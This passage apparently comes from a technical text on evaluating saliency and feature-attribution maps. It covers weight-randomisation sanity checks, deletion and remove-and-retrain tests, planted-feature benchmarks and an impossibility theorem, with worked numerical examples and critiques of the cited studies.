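1. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
2. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights are left.
3. Compare the map from each step with the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows which layers a method depends on.

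The label test changes what the network learns. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the network has to memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The team then compared this network's maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

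The tests on photographs used Inception v3, which was randomised in 17 blocks. The tests on handwritten digits used two small networks, one convolutional (99.2% accuracy) and one fully connected (98.7%). The same two designs were also trained on images of clothing. Only the small networks went through the label test.

They measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores;
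- the rank correlation of the absolute scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), for photographs only;
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map, also for photographs only.

All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero for comparisons between gradient maps and random noise. A clearly positive value therefore means that two maps share some structure, but we can't determine from the measures whether that structure comes from the network.

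| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Gradient × Input, IG | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly any change | Map changes, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

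Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also hardly changed when the weights were randomized. This is expected, because the product keeps the pattern of the guided backpropagation map.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. They gave no simple verdict on Gradient × Input and IG. For these two methods, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the other three measures stayed higher and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues later removed the input multiplier and showed that it accounts for much of this remaining similarity.

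Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM was among the highest of all the methods, close to that of guided backpropagation, so it would have failed if SSIM had been the only measure. Its SSIM was probably high because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which gives neighbouring pixels nearly equal scores, and two flat windows of similar brightness have an SSIM close to 1.

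Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They computed maps with the network's trained weights and with completely random ones, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. This is a practical danger in medicine, because a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had been trained.

### When both networks may mark the same object

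Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps from a trained network and a random one may both be right. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network has to use it. A random network also responds mainly to the digit, because the rest of the image is black. A good method could therefore mark the digit in both cases and fail the test. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

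They express the objection as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the map S. The map depends on the image and the model, which gives the arrows X → S and M → S. The task determines what the trained model has learned and which images we test it on, which gives T → M and T → X. The model and the map are therefore also connected through a "back-door" path, M ← T → X → S. Yona and Greenfeld close this path by averaging over tasks:

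effect(x) = Σ_t [S(x, M_t) − S(x, M′)] · P(t | x)

Here M_t is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. Adebayo and colleagues measured the bracketed difference only for ordinary tasks.

The test swaps the networks while holding the image X fixed, which already blocks the back-door path, so "confounding" isn't quite the right word for this problem. The task still matters in practice, because a method may barely react to the weights on one task and react strongly on another. The differences in the formula have signs, so opposite changes on two tasks could cancel, and it would be safer to average their sizes.

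Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should use something that a random one would not single out:

| Task | Images | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Half digits | Handwritten digits, half of them with one half deleted | Whether the digit is complete |
| Two objects | A digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | The added shape (one network) or the digit (another network) |
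| Paired photographs | Two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photograph from a fixed group of five classes |

Both two-object networks reached 99% accuracy, and the network for paired photographs, a fine-tuned ResNet18, reached about 77%. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation marked the shape for the network that predicted shapes and the digit for the network that predicted digits. On the photographs, it marked the espresso, which determined the label, for the fine-tuned network, but marked both pictures for a ResNet18 with random weights and for one without fine-tuning. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass and that the test gives no reason to prefer either.

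This shows that guided maps can depend on training, but the evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and it doesn't show which weights matter. Networks trained on different tasks can have different filters in their early layers, which guided maps mostly reflect. A stricter experiment would train one network with two output layers, one for the shape and one for the digit, on top of the same filters. If switching outputs still moved the guided map between the shape and the digit, the map would have to depend on the upper layers.

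The objection also doesn't explain the X-ray result, because two networks could both rightly respond to the bones without their maps matching in fine detail.

Yona and Greenfeld discuss only the weight test, but their argument also applies to shuffled labels. A network that memorises arbitrary labels for handwritten digits can distinguish the images only by their strokes. An accurate map of that network should therefore also mark the strokes, though not necessarily with the same signs.

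### What a random upper part inherits from the trained lower part

The weight test randomises the top layers first, so the bottom layers stay trained for most of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a correct map should then keep some of its structure.

A small network with three inputs, each equal to 1, shows why. One hidden neuron copies the first input, so its value is 1. Another multiplies the second input by 0.1, so its value is 0.1. Neither neuron uses the third input. The output is a weighted sum of the two neurons, and we randomise only the two weights in that sum.

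| | Output weights | Output | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, 3) | 2.3 | (2, 0.3, 0) |
| Randomised | (−0.7, 1.2) | −0.58 | (−0.7, 0.12, 0) |

The output has changed completely, and both maps are exactly right. Yet the third input scores zero in both, as it would with any output weights, because the lower layer does not use it. The first input also keeps the largest absolute score. This happens in about 94% of cases if we draw the two weights from a normal distribution with mean 0, because the second weight must be more than ten times as large as the first in absolute value to reverse the order. The sign of each score is random.

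Binder and colleagues prove a general version for a single neuron with random weights. Suppose its inputs fall into a strong group and a weak group, every strong input is at least K times as large as every weak one, and there are r weak inputs for each strong one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

½ − arctan(K/√r)/π

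For K = 10, this limit is 3% if the groups are equally large, but 25% if there are 100 weak inputs for each strong one. Strong activations are therefore likely to dominate unless weak ones greatly outnumber them. Binder and colleagues put activation statistics from three trained networks into the formula and got mostly low probabilities.

They also show the effect in VGG-16. They kept the layers up to the twelfth, randomised the rest with five different seeds and explained the output with LRP. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent in the maps, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed almost blank. The map of the twelfth layer's activations was similar, which suggests that the trained lower layers had determined much of the pattern.

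Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the output of ResNet-34, and the scores of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, because most of it came through the skip connection, which has no weights to randomise. A completely new map would have misrepresented the network, whose behaviour was largely the same.

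The skip-connection result applies mainly to the variant that randomises one layer at a time. The standard test randomises the output layer first, so the class scores become meaningless immediately. All of these arguments apply only to networks that are partly random. Once the first layer is random too, there are no trained features left for the map to reflect, so the arguments are no defence of guided backpropagation, which produces the same X-ray map even with completely random weights.

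### Why noise gets the best score

If lower similarity counts as a better result, a method can improve its score by producing noisy maps. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM, rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps. Unless the two maps tend to be opposites, each measure gives its best value when they are unrelated, as two images of random noise are.

Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, the covariance between the maps stays the same but both variances double, so the correlation falls to 0.4. If the noise has nine times the map's variance, the correlation falls to 0.08. Adding noise therefore makes the method seem far more sensitive to the weights, even though it only makes the maps worse.

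Neighbouring pixels in deep ReLU networks often have very different gradients, so gradient maps statistically resemble noise. In tests by Binder and colleagues, the scaled mean squared difference for the gradient and IG came close to 2, the value for two unrelated maps whose scores average zero. The gradient is still the exact slope of the network, but because its maps resemble noise, we can't tell from a low similarity whether a method tracks the weights closely or merely produces erratic maps.

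Binder and colleagues began their investigation because two kinds of test ranked explanation methods differently. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph and recorded how far the prediction fell. It fell further when the patches were chosen using guided backpropagation or any of several versions of LRP than when they were chosen using the gradient, Gradient × Input or IG. The randomisation test, however, ranked guided backpropagation below those three methods.

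Either test could be at fault in this disagreement. Blurring removes the most detail from areas with edges and texture, and guided maps tend to mark these areas whatever the network predicts, so the patch test may favour guided maps for a reason unrelated to the prediction. An edge detector would be a useful control. If it also found influential patches, success in the patch test would provide little information about the model.

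Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the map, not to rank methods whose maps both change.

### Repairs to the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the test that are meant to be usable for comparisons.

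| | Original | Smooth version | Efficient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of randomisation | From the output down | From the input up | All layers at once |
| Maps | One per network | Average over 50 noisy copies of the image | One per network |
| Measure | Similarity of two maps | Similarity of two averaged maps | Rise in the map's entropy |

**The order in which layers are randomised** makes a large difference to the results. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to chance (about 0.1%) after Hedström and colleagues randomised a single layer, whether they started at the input or the output. But the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the input, and the gaps between methods shrank. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP, had seemed almost unaffected when randomisation started at the output, but their maps changed clearly when it started at the input.

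Starting at the input avoids the problem of inherited features, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Even a method that used only the first layer would give a different explanation after the first step. Guided backpropagation's better result in this order therefore doesn't answer the main complaint about it, which is that it largely ignores the upper layers. Randomising from the top tests whether a method depends on the layers that choose between classes, whereas randomising from the bottom tests only whether it depends on the weights at all.

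**Averaging over noisy copies** reduces the advantage of noisy methods. As expected, the similarity scores of gradient methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule hardly changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise in individual maps therefore explains only a small part of the gap, at least at this noise level.

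The averaging also turns the gradient into SmoothGrad, so this version of the test evaluates SmoothGrad instead of the gradient. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that it blurs the distinction between the two methods, and that removing noise before the test may misrepresent a method whose users will see the noise.

**The entropy version** doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. A map with most pixels in one bin has low entropy, and a map with scores spread evenly over the bins has high entropy. The result of the test is the relative increase

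(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a positive value, because there is nothing orderly to explain in a random network. Pure noise should score about zero, since its entropy is the same before and after the weights are randomised. This fixes the worst flaw of the original test, and random maps did rank lower in the new version, although in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

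One reason may be that entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. Suppose a trained network's map gives 10% of the pixels a high score and the rest a low one. Its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map gives high scores to a completely different 10%, its entropy is also 0.33, so the result is zero. If it gives high scores to half of the pixels, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the result is a strong pass, even if that half includes the original 10%. The measure therefore detects whether a map has become more disordered, but it can miss other changes.

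Replacing trained weights with random ones may not make the gradient map more disordered, because the gradient map of an untrained convolutional network can be a fairly orderly picture of edges.

The choice of test version considerably affects how the methods rank. In the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding, and no method ranked best on every network.

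To compare how trustworthy the three versions of the test are, Hedström and colleagues checked whether each version's results stayed stable under tiny disturbances of the images or weights and changed under severe ones. They combined these checks into a reliability score from 0 to 1, for four groups of explanation methods on each of four combinations of network and dataset. The entropy version scored highest in nine of the 16 cases, the smooth version in seven and the original in none. But the improvements over the original are modest, since the published scores average 0.65 for the entropy version, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.61 for the original. Stability also doesn't show that a test measures the right thing.

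Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested reacted to randomisation to some degree. If we use the test only as Binder and colleagues recommend, all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass.

### A map that keeps its pattern and changes its scale

Researchers continue to report the weight test for new methods, and the result can still depend on the choice of measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights, and the difference between their outputs equals the original output. It then adapts existing methods to explain the pair. SplitLRP applies LRP, and SplitCAM applies a relative of Grad-CAM.

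They randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the maps before and after. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so by Binder and colleagues' argument the maps should remain somewhat similar. The table shows some of the results, with lower values meaning a larger change.

| Method | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (layer 7) | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
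| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLift | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| IG | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Saliency map | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| SplitCAM (layer 12) | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |

SplitLRP did not react to the new weights at all by rank correlation, but it reacted more than IG and DeepLift did by SSIM. SplitCAM has the lowest SSIM in the table but a much higher HOG similarity and rank correlation than IG. Zimmermann and Loho say that SplitCAM and SplitGrad, a related gradient method, depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights, more than any baseline, but their figures support this only for SSIM.

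They argue that SplitLRP is insensitive because gradients explode when every weight is non-negative, which makes changes in the last layers insignificant. The rank-one theorem of Sixt and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. SplitLRP also passes relevance through many non-negative matrices, so new weights in the top layers would only multiply the whole map by a constant.

This would also explain why the measures disagree. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, but SSIM depends on brightness and contrast as well as pattern. If one map is c times the other, SSIM is roughly (2c/(1 + c²))², which is 0.48 for c = 2.5. Scaling a map by 2.5 could therefore produce SplitLRP's SSIM without changing its pattern, provided nobody rescaled the maps before comparing them. Viewers would not notice the difference once plotting software had rescaled the maps.

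The saliency map's rank correlation of 0.416 is hard to compare with the 0.102 for IG. IG scores can be positive or negative, so randomisation can scramble their signs, whereas the saliency map contains only absolute values.

*Hidden Monotonicity* reports all three measures, so these disagreements are visible. A paper that reported only SSIM could have presented SplitLRP as more sensitive to the weights than IG. Using only rank correlation could understate sensitivity, because it would miss a real collapse in the size of the scores, such as the one in the weather model Aurora.

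*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players choose a route from the output to the input, so each explanation corresponds to a probability distribution over routes. The paper compares these distributions instead of the finished maps, because a map records only how much relevance arrives at each pixel, and two networks can have similar maps even if their routes differ. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. This distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even where their maps stayed similar.

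The result shows that the weights affected the backward calculation but that the effect was lost in the projection onto pixels. This helps locate the failure, but someone who sees only the map still can't detect the weights' effect.

### What a failure and a pass establish

A method's failure is most informative when all the weights are random, the signed scores still match those for the trained network, and the task gives the trained network something specific to learn. In the paired photographs, for instance, a method that marked both pictures equally for the trained and the random network could not show which picture the trained network relies on. If a method fails only when the upper layers are random, its maps may still show what the lower layers respond to, but they are poor evidence about why the network chose one class over another.

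When only the absolute scores agree, we first need to measure how much agreement the method would produce without a network. For Gradient × Input and IG, we can do this as Adebayo and colleagues did, by multiplying the same image by two random vectors and comparing the products. If the trained and random networks' maps are no more alike than these products, the multiplier alone can explain the similarity.

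Passing the test shows that the weights affect the map, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A method that multiplied every gradient by −1 would pass whenever the gradient did, even though every sign in its maps would be wrong.

A low similarity after randomisation is also weaker evidence that a method's maps depend on training if two well-trained networks have dissimilar maps. As a rough estimate from measurements by Woerl and colleagues on 30 copies of ResNet18, the gradient maps of two equally accurate copies should have a cosine similarity of about 0.24, compared with 0.85 for Grad-CAM. If randomising the network reduced a gradient map's similarity to the original from 1 to 0, about three-quarters of that fall would also have occurred if we had replaced the network with another trained copy, so only the remaining quarter would reflect the loss of training.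 For Grad-CAM, most of the fall would reflect the loss of training.

Adding a retrained network to the test would make this comparison routine. This requires one more training run, which takes little compute for a digit classifier but may be infeasible for a large language model.

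## Tests that change the input or plant a known answer

Replacing a network's weights shows whether a map depends on the model at all. We can test whether the right features have high scores by removing the high-scoring features and observing how the output changes, or by building a task whose decisive feature we already know. Both kinds of test introduce their own artefacts.

### A deletion curve worked by hand

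A deletion test removes features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. A network needs a number in every position, so removing a feature means overwriting it with a fill value, such as grey for a pixel. Suppose a model's output is 10, and four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to it relative to the fill value.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
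|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Random order (average) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest contribution first | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

A lower average is better because it means the influential features were removed first. The insertion test restores features instead, and a higher average is better. In this example, its best order gives 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10.

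This test favours maps of contribution over maps of sensitivity. The order that scores best ranks features by their contribution relative to the fill value. For an additive model like this one, IG gives that order when its baseline is the fill value. A correct gradient map can score worse, because overwriting a feature that already equals the fill value changes nothing, however large its gradient.

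### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A photograph with many pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may fail on it even if those pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by overwriting a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

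Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It overwrites the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly. They built 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

On three collections of photographs, removing pixels according to their gradient, IG or guided backpropagation scores lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. These three methods also did no better than an edge detector. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random. Part of the difference comes from discarding signs, because squaring the scores lifted the three basic methods slightly above random.

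Like DiffROAR, however, ROAR tests the data rather than the model, and a toy example from Hooker and colleagues shows how the results can differ. Each input has 16 features. Four contain the signal, and all 16 contain the same source of noise in different amounts. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they regard as the worst possible order. The fitted model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until those 12 features were gone.

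The 12 features are suppressor variables, so removing them damages the fitted model. Retrained models don't need them because the four remaining features can be combined to cancel the shared noise. Hooker and colleagues instead conclude that the test without retraining scored a bad ranking too highly.

If two features carry the same information, a retrained network switches to the second when the first is removed, so its accuracy may not fall even if the original network used only the first. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, because it drops sharply once the last redundant feature is removed.

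### When the holes reveal the class

Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the erased regions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the map is good, the test erases the object and leaves a grey patch in its place. The retrained network still answers correctly from the patch's position, so the good map gets a bad score.

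To measure the leak on CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which mark the removed pixels but contain no image. For one method the accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. They break down the information that a retrained network can use as

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the image after filling, and I measures how much information two quantities share. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the class information in the remaining pixels once we know the mask. The second is the class information in the mask itself. The third cancels the second if the filled image hides the mask, but it is zero if a constant fill lets a network identify exactly which pixels are missing.

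Their correction, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.5. When missing pixels are adjacent, ROAD solves for their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the exact averages.

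Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods with each fill and checked whether different versions of the test agreed.

| Rank correlation between test versions | Constant fill | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Removing most and least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same two orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
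| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because retraining hardly changes the ranking with the new fill. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

Different versions of a test can agree and still measure the wrong thing, because they may share a bias. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the surrounding pixels can almost restore an isolated missing pixel, but not the middle of a large hole. Removing scattered pixels therefore does little damage, however much the network relied on them.

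In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show how much the shape of the removed region matters. They ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random mask, neither of which uses a model.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with scattered pixels removed | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy with one rectangle removed | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

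A random rectangle would therefore count as a much better explanation than random pixels. Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps, or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. Each change improved the average ROAR or ROAD score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it.

Blurring can still improve a map for a good reason, since averaging neighbouring scores removes noise and may make a real pattern clearer. A fairer control would be a mask of the same shape in the wrong place, such as one from another photograph. Smoothness does not help in every test, since the smoothed networks had worse deletion scores.

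### An audit of a weather model

GNN-VIEW is a browser tool for inspecting weather and ocean models built as graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points on a map. In October 2026, Lucatelli and colleagues published an audit of its explanations that combines weight randomisation with deletion and has a control for each test. They generated explanations for two forecasts of Hurricane Laura and 100 other forecasts. They also generated explanations for five copies of the model with completely random weights.

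| Comparison | What it tests | Result for IG |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random | Whether training affects the map | Less similar than two random networks |
| Random with random | How similar maps are without training | The reference for the row above |
| Trained with input | Whether the map copies the input | Spatial patterns almost unrelated, rankings of variables partly similar |
| Random with input | How far an untrained network's map copies the input | The reference for the row above |

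They used the Pearson correlation for spatial maps and Kendall's correlation for rankings of the 166 input fields. Kendall's correlation counts how many pairs of fields appear in the same order in both lists.

The correlation between the trained network's maps and an untrained network's maps is hard to interpret without a baseline. The correlation between two untrained networks' maps provides one, and it is higher. Some of the similarity between untrained networks probably comes from a skip connection that adds the previous value at the target location directly to the forecast, and so contributes the same score in every copy of the network.

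The near-zero spatial correlation with the input is weaker evidence than it seems, because most scores far from the target are close to zero. If the input has mean zero and the same variance everywhere, a map that copied it perfectly in 1% of the grid cells and was zero elsewhere would have a correlation of only √0.01 = 0.1 with the whole input. Comparing the map with the input only near the target would be a stricter test.

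For the deletion tests, Lucatelli and colleagues reset inputs to their training averages and measured how far the forecast moved in either direction. They never deleted the target's own previous value, because the direct connection would make any ranking that put it first look good. They deleted single numbers in order of IG score, in order of their field's size, and in random order. They also deleted whole fields in order of IG score and in random order.

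Random order is not a sufficient control. Suppose, for example, that three fields differ from their averages by 4, 2 and 1, and the model's slopes for them are 0.5, 3 and 1. Resetting each one to its average changes the forecast by 2, 6 and 1.

| Order of removal | Change after one field | Change after two fields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By IG score | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| By input size | 2 | 8 | 5 |
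| Random | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Ordering inputs by their distance from the average beats random order here without using the model, because resetting an unusual value changes the input more. IG multiplies by the same distance, so it could beat random order for this reason alone. It must also beat the distance order to show that the model's gradients contribute something.

When Lucatelli and colleagues deleted single numbers, following the IG order changed the forecast more than either control did. The earlier test, which removed whole fields one at a time, also favoured IG over input size.

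The test resets fields to the same averages that IG uses as its baseline, so it shows only that IG works relative to the average state, not that this is the comparison a forecaster needs.

The hurricane model predicted temperature near the ground well, and the same variable six hours earlier dominated the ranking for that forecast. It predicted rainfall badly. In the rainfall ranking, temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) at high altitudes came first, while moisture and wind hardly appeared. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the model relies on large-scale circulation instead of the processes that produce rain. Deletion supports the claim that these fields affect the forecast, but the hypothesis that relying on them caused the error needs a separate test.

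### Planting the decisive feature

Synthetic data avoid the fill-value problem because their designers know how to generate a realistic replacement, and they also know where the signal is. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 datasets, most with 50 variables over 50 time steps. Within a chosen region, usually a box covering some variables at some times, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Everything outside the region was noise.

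They trained recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and kept those with more than 95% accuracy. For each map they measured precision (how much of the highlighted area lies in the box) and recall (how much of the box the map highlights).

The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables. If one variable mattered at a time step, nearly all the others got high scores there too. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. Maps were much better when an ordinary convolutional network treated the whole recording as an image. A steep fall in accuracy after deletion was also a poor guide to map quality, since the methods that produced it often had the lowest precision and recall.

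Ismail and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may lie in the first layer. Suppose that layer mixes all the variables at time t into one number, h_t = Σ w_i·x_it. By the chain rule, the gradient for variable i is w_i multiplied by the gradient for h_t. If the output is sensitive to h_t, every variable with a sizeable weight gets a high score, including those without a signal. The gradients would then be correct, because the network does respond to those variables, much as networks trained on BlockMNIST respond to the empty block. Real layers compute many mixtures, which should weaken the effect.

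Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, hides one time step at a time and measures how much the whole map changes. At the important steps, it does the same for each variable, then multiplies the time score by the variable score. For the temporal convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving one. The gains are modest and require at least 50 extra maps per input. Multiplying the two scores suits rectangular boxes particularly well.

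Newer tools make such tests easier to repeat. The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a class-specific pattern to a background signal, records the pattern's position and computes the usual scores. For images, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It counts any score on the background as an error because the scenes do not predict the class. That seems too strict for the empty shapes, since the background visible inside a shape shows that it is empty.

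A planted feature may also be too easy to find. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial structures that stand out visually, such as lesions inserted into medical scans, can inflate a method's score. A method that highlights strong contrasts would mark them whether or not the model used them. The paper recommends planting features that blend into the image.

### When the model takes another route

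All these benchmarks assume that the model uses the planted feature as the benchmark's designers intended. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives a minimal counterexample with one training image per class. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when they contained only the edge objects, but it did no better than chance when they contained only the central ones. A benchmark that counts both objects as relevant would penalise a method for correctly leaving out the central one.

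Annotated photographs and X-rays have the same weakness. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared maps with outlines of animals and diseased areas of the lung. Some models predicted well even though their maps had almost no precision when measured against the outlines. These models may have used other parts of the image, or the maps may have been wrong. The outlines can also be very small. In one set of chest X-rays they cover 1.4% of the image on average, so random scores would have a precision of about 1.4%.

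There are several ways to close off other routes:

- **Change the labels.** *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) first weakens the link between the original images and their labels, then adds a watermark that predicts the new labels. If the new labels were completely random, any accuracy above chance on new images would have to come from the watermark.
- **Build the model by hand.** *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, because many different trained models can fit the same data equally well. We then know the right answer for the model itself, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained network with less orderly slopes.
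- **Test the trained model.** *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a benchmark that changes parts of the objects in its images and derives each part's importance from the change in the prediction. This measures what the model uses, although the changed images must still look familiar to it.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model would respond if that feature changed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their chance of approval. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

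Three one-feature models illustrate the main idea. Each model is made of straight lines between the points in the table. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | IG score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same IG score, but raising the feature increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. A and C behave identically near the input, yet their scores have opposite signs. These results follow from completeness, because with one feature the score must equal f(1) − f(0), which depends on the model's behaviour far from the input.

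The general theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last requirement.

Suppose a user looks at the score and decides whether the model is locally rising or falling. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models in question, and q the lowest over all the falling ones. The theorem states that

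p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves the same, with ½ for each. The proof generalises the example of models A and B. For any two local behaviours, it constructs a pair of models with the same score, so the user must give both the same answer.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over simple models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases if the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between ½ and 1. This claim needs a further condition, such as baselines with an average of zero. With n = 2 and the single baseline 0.9, the average of x² is 0.81, but the signs differ in only about 1% of cases, because a baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a slope.

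The experiments used networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with the attribution scores. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

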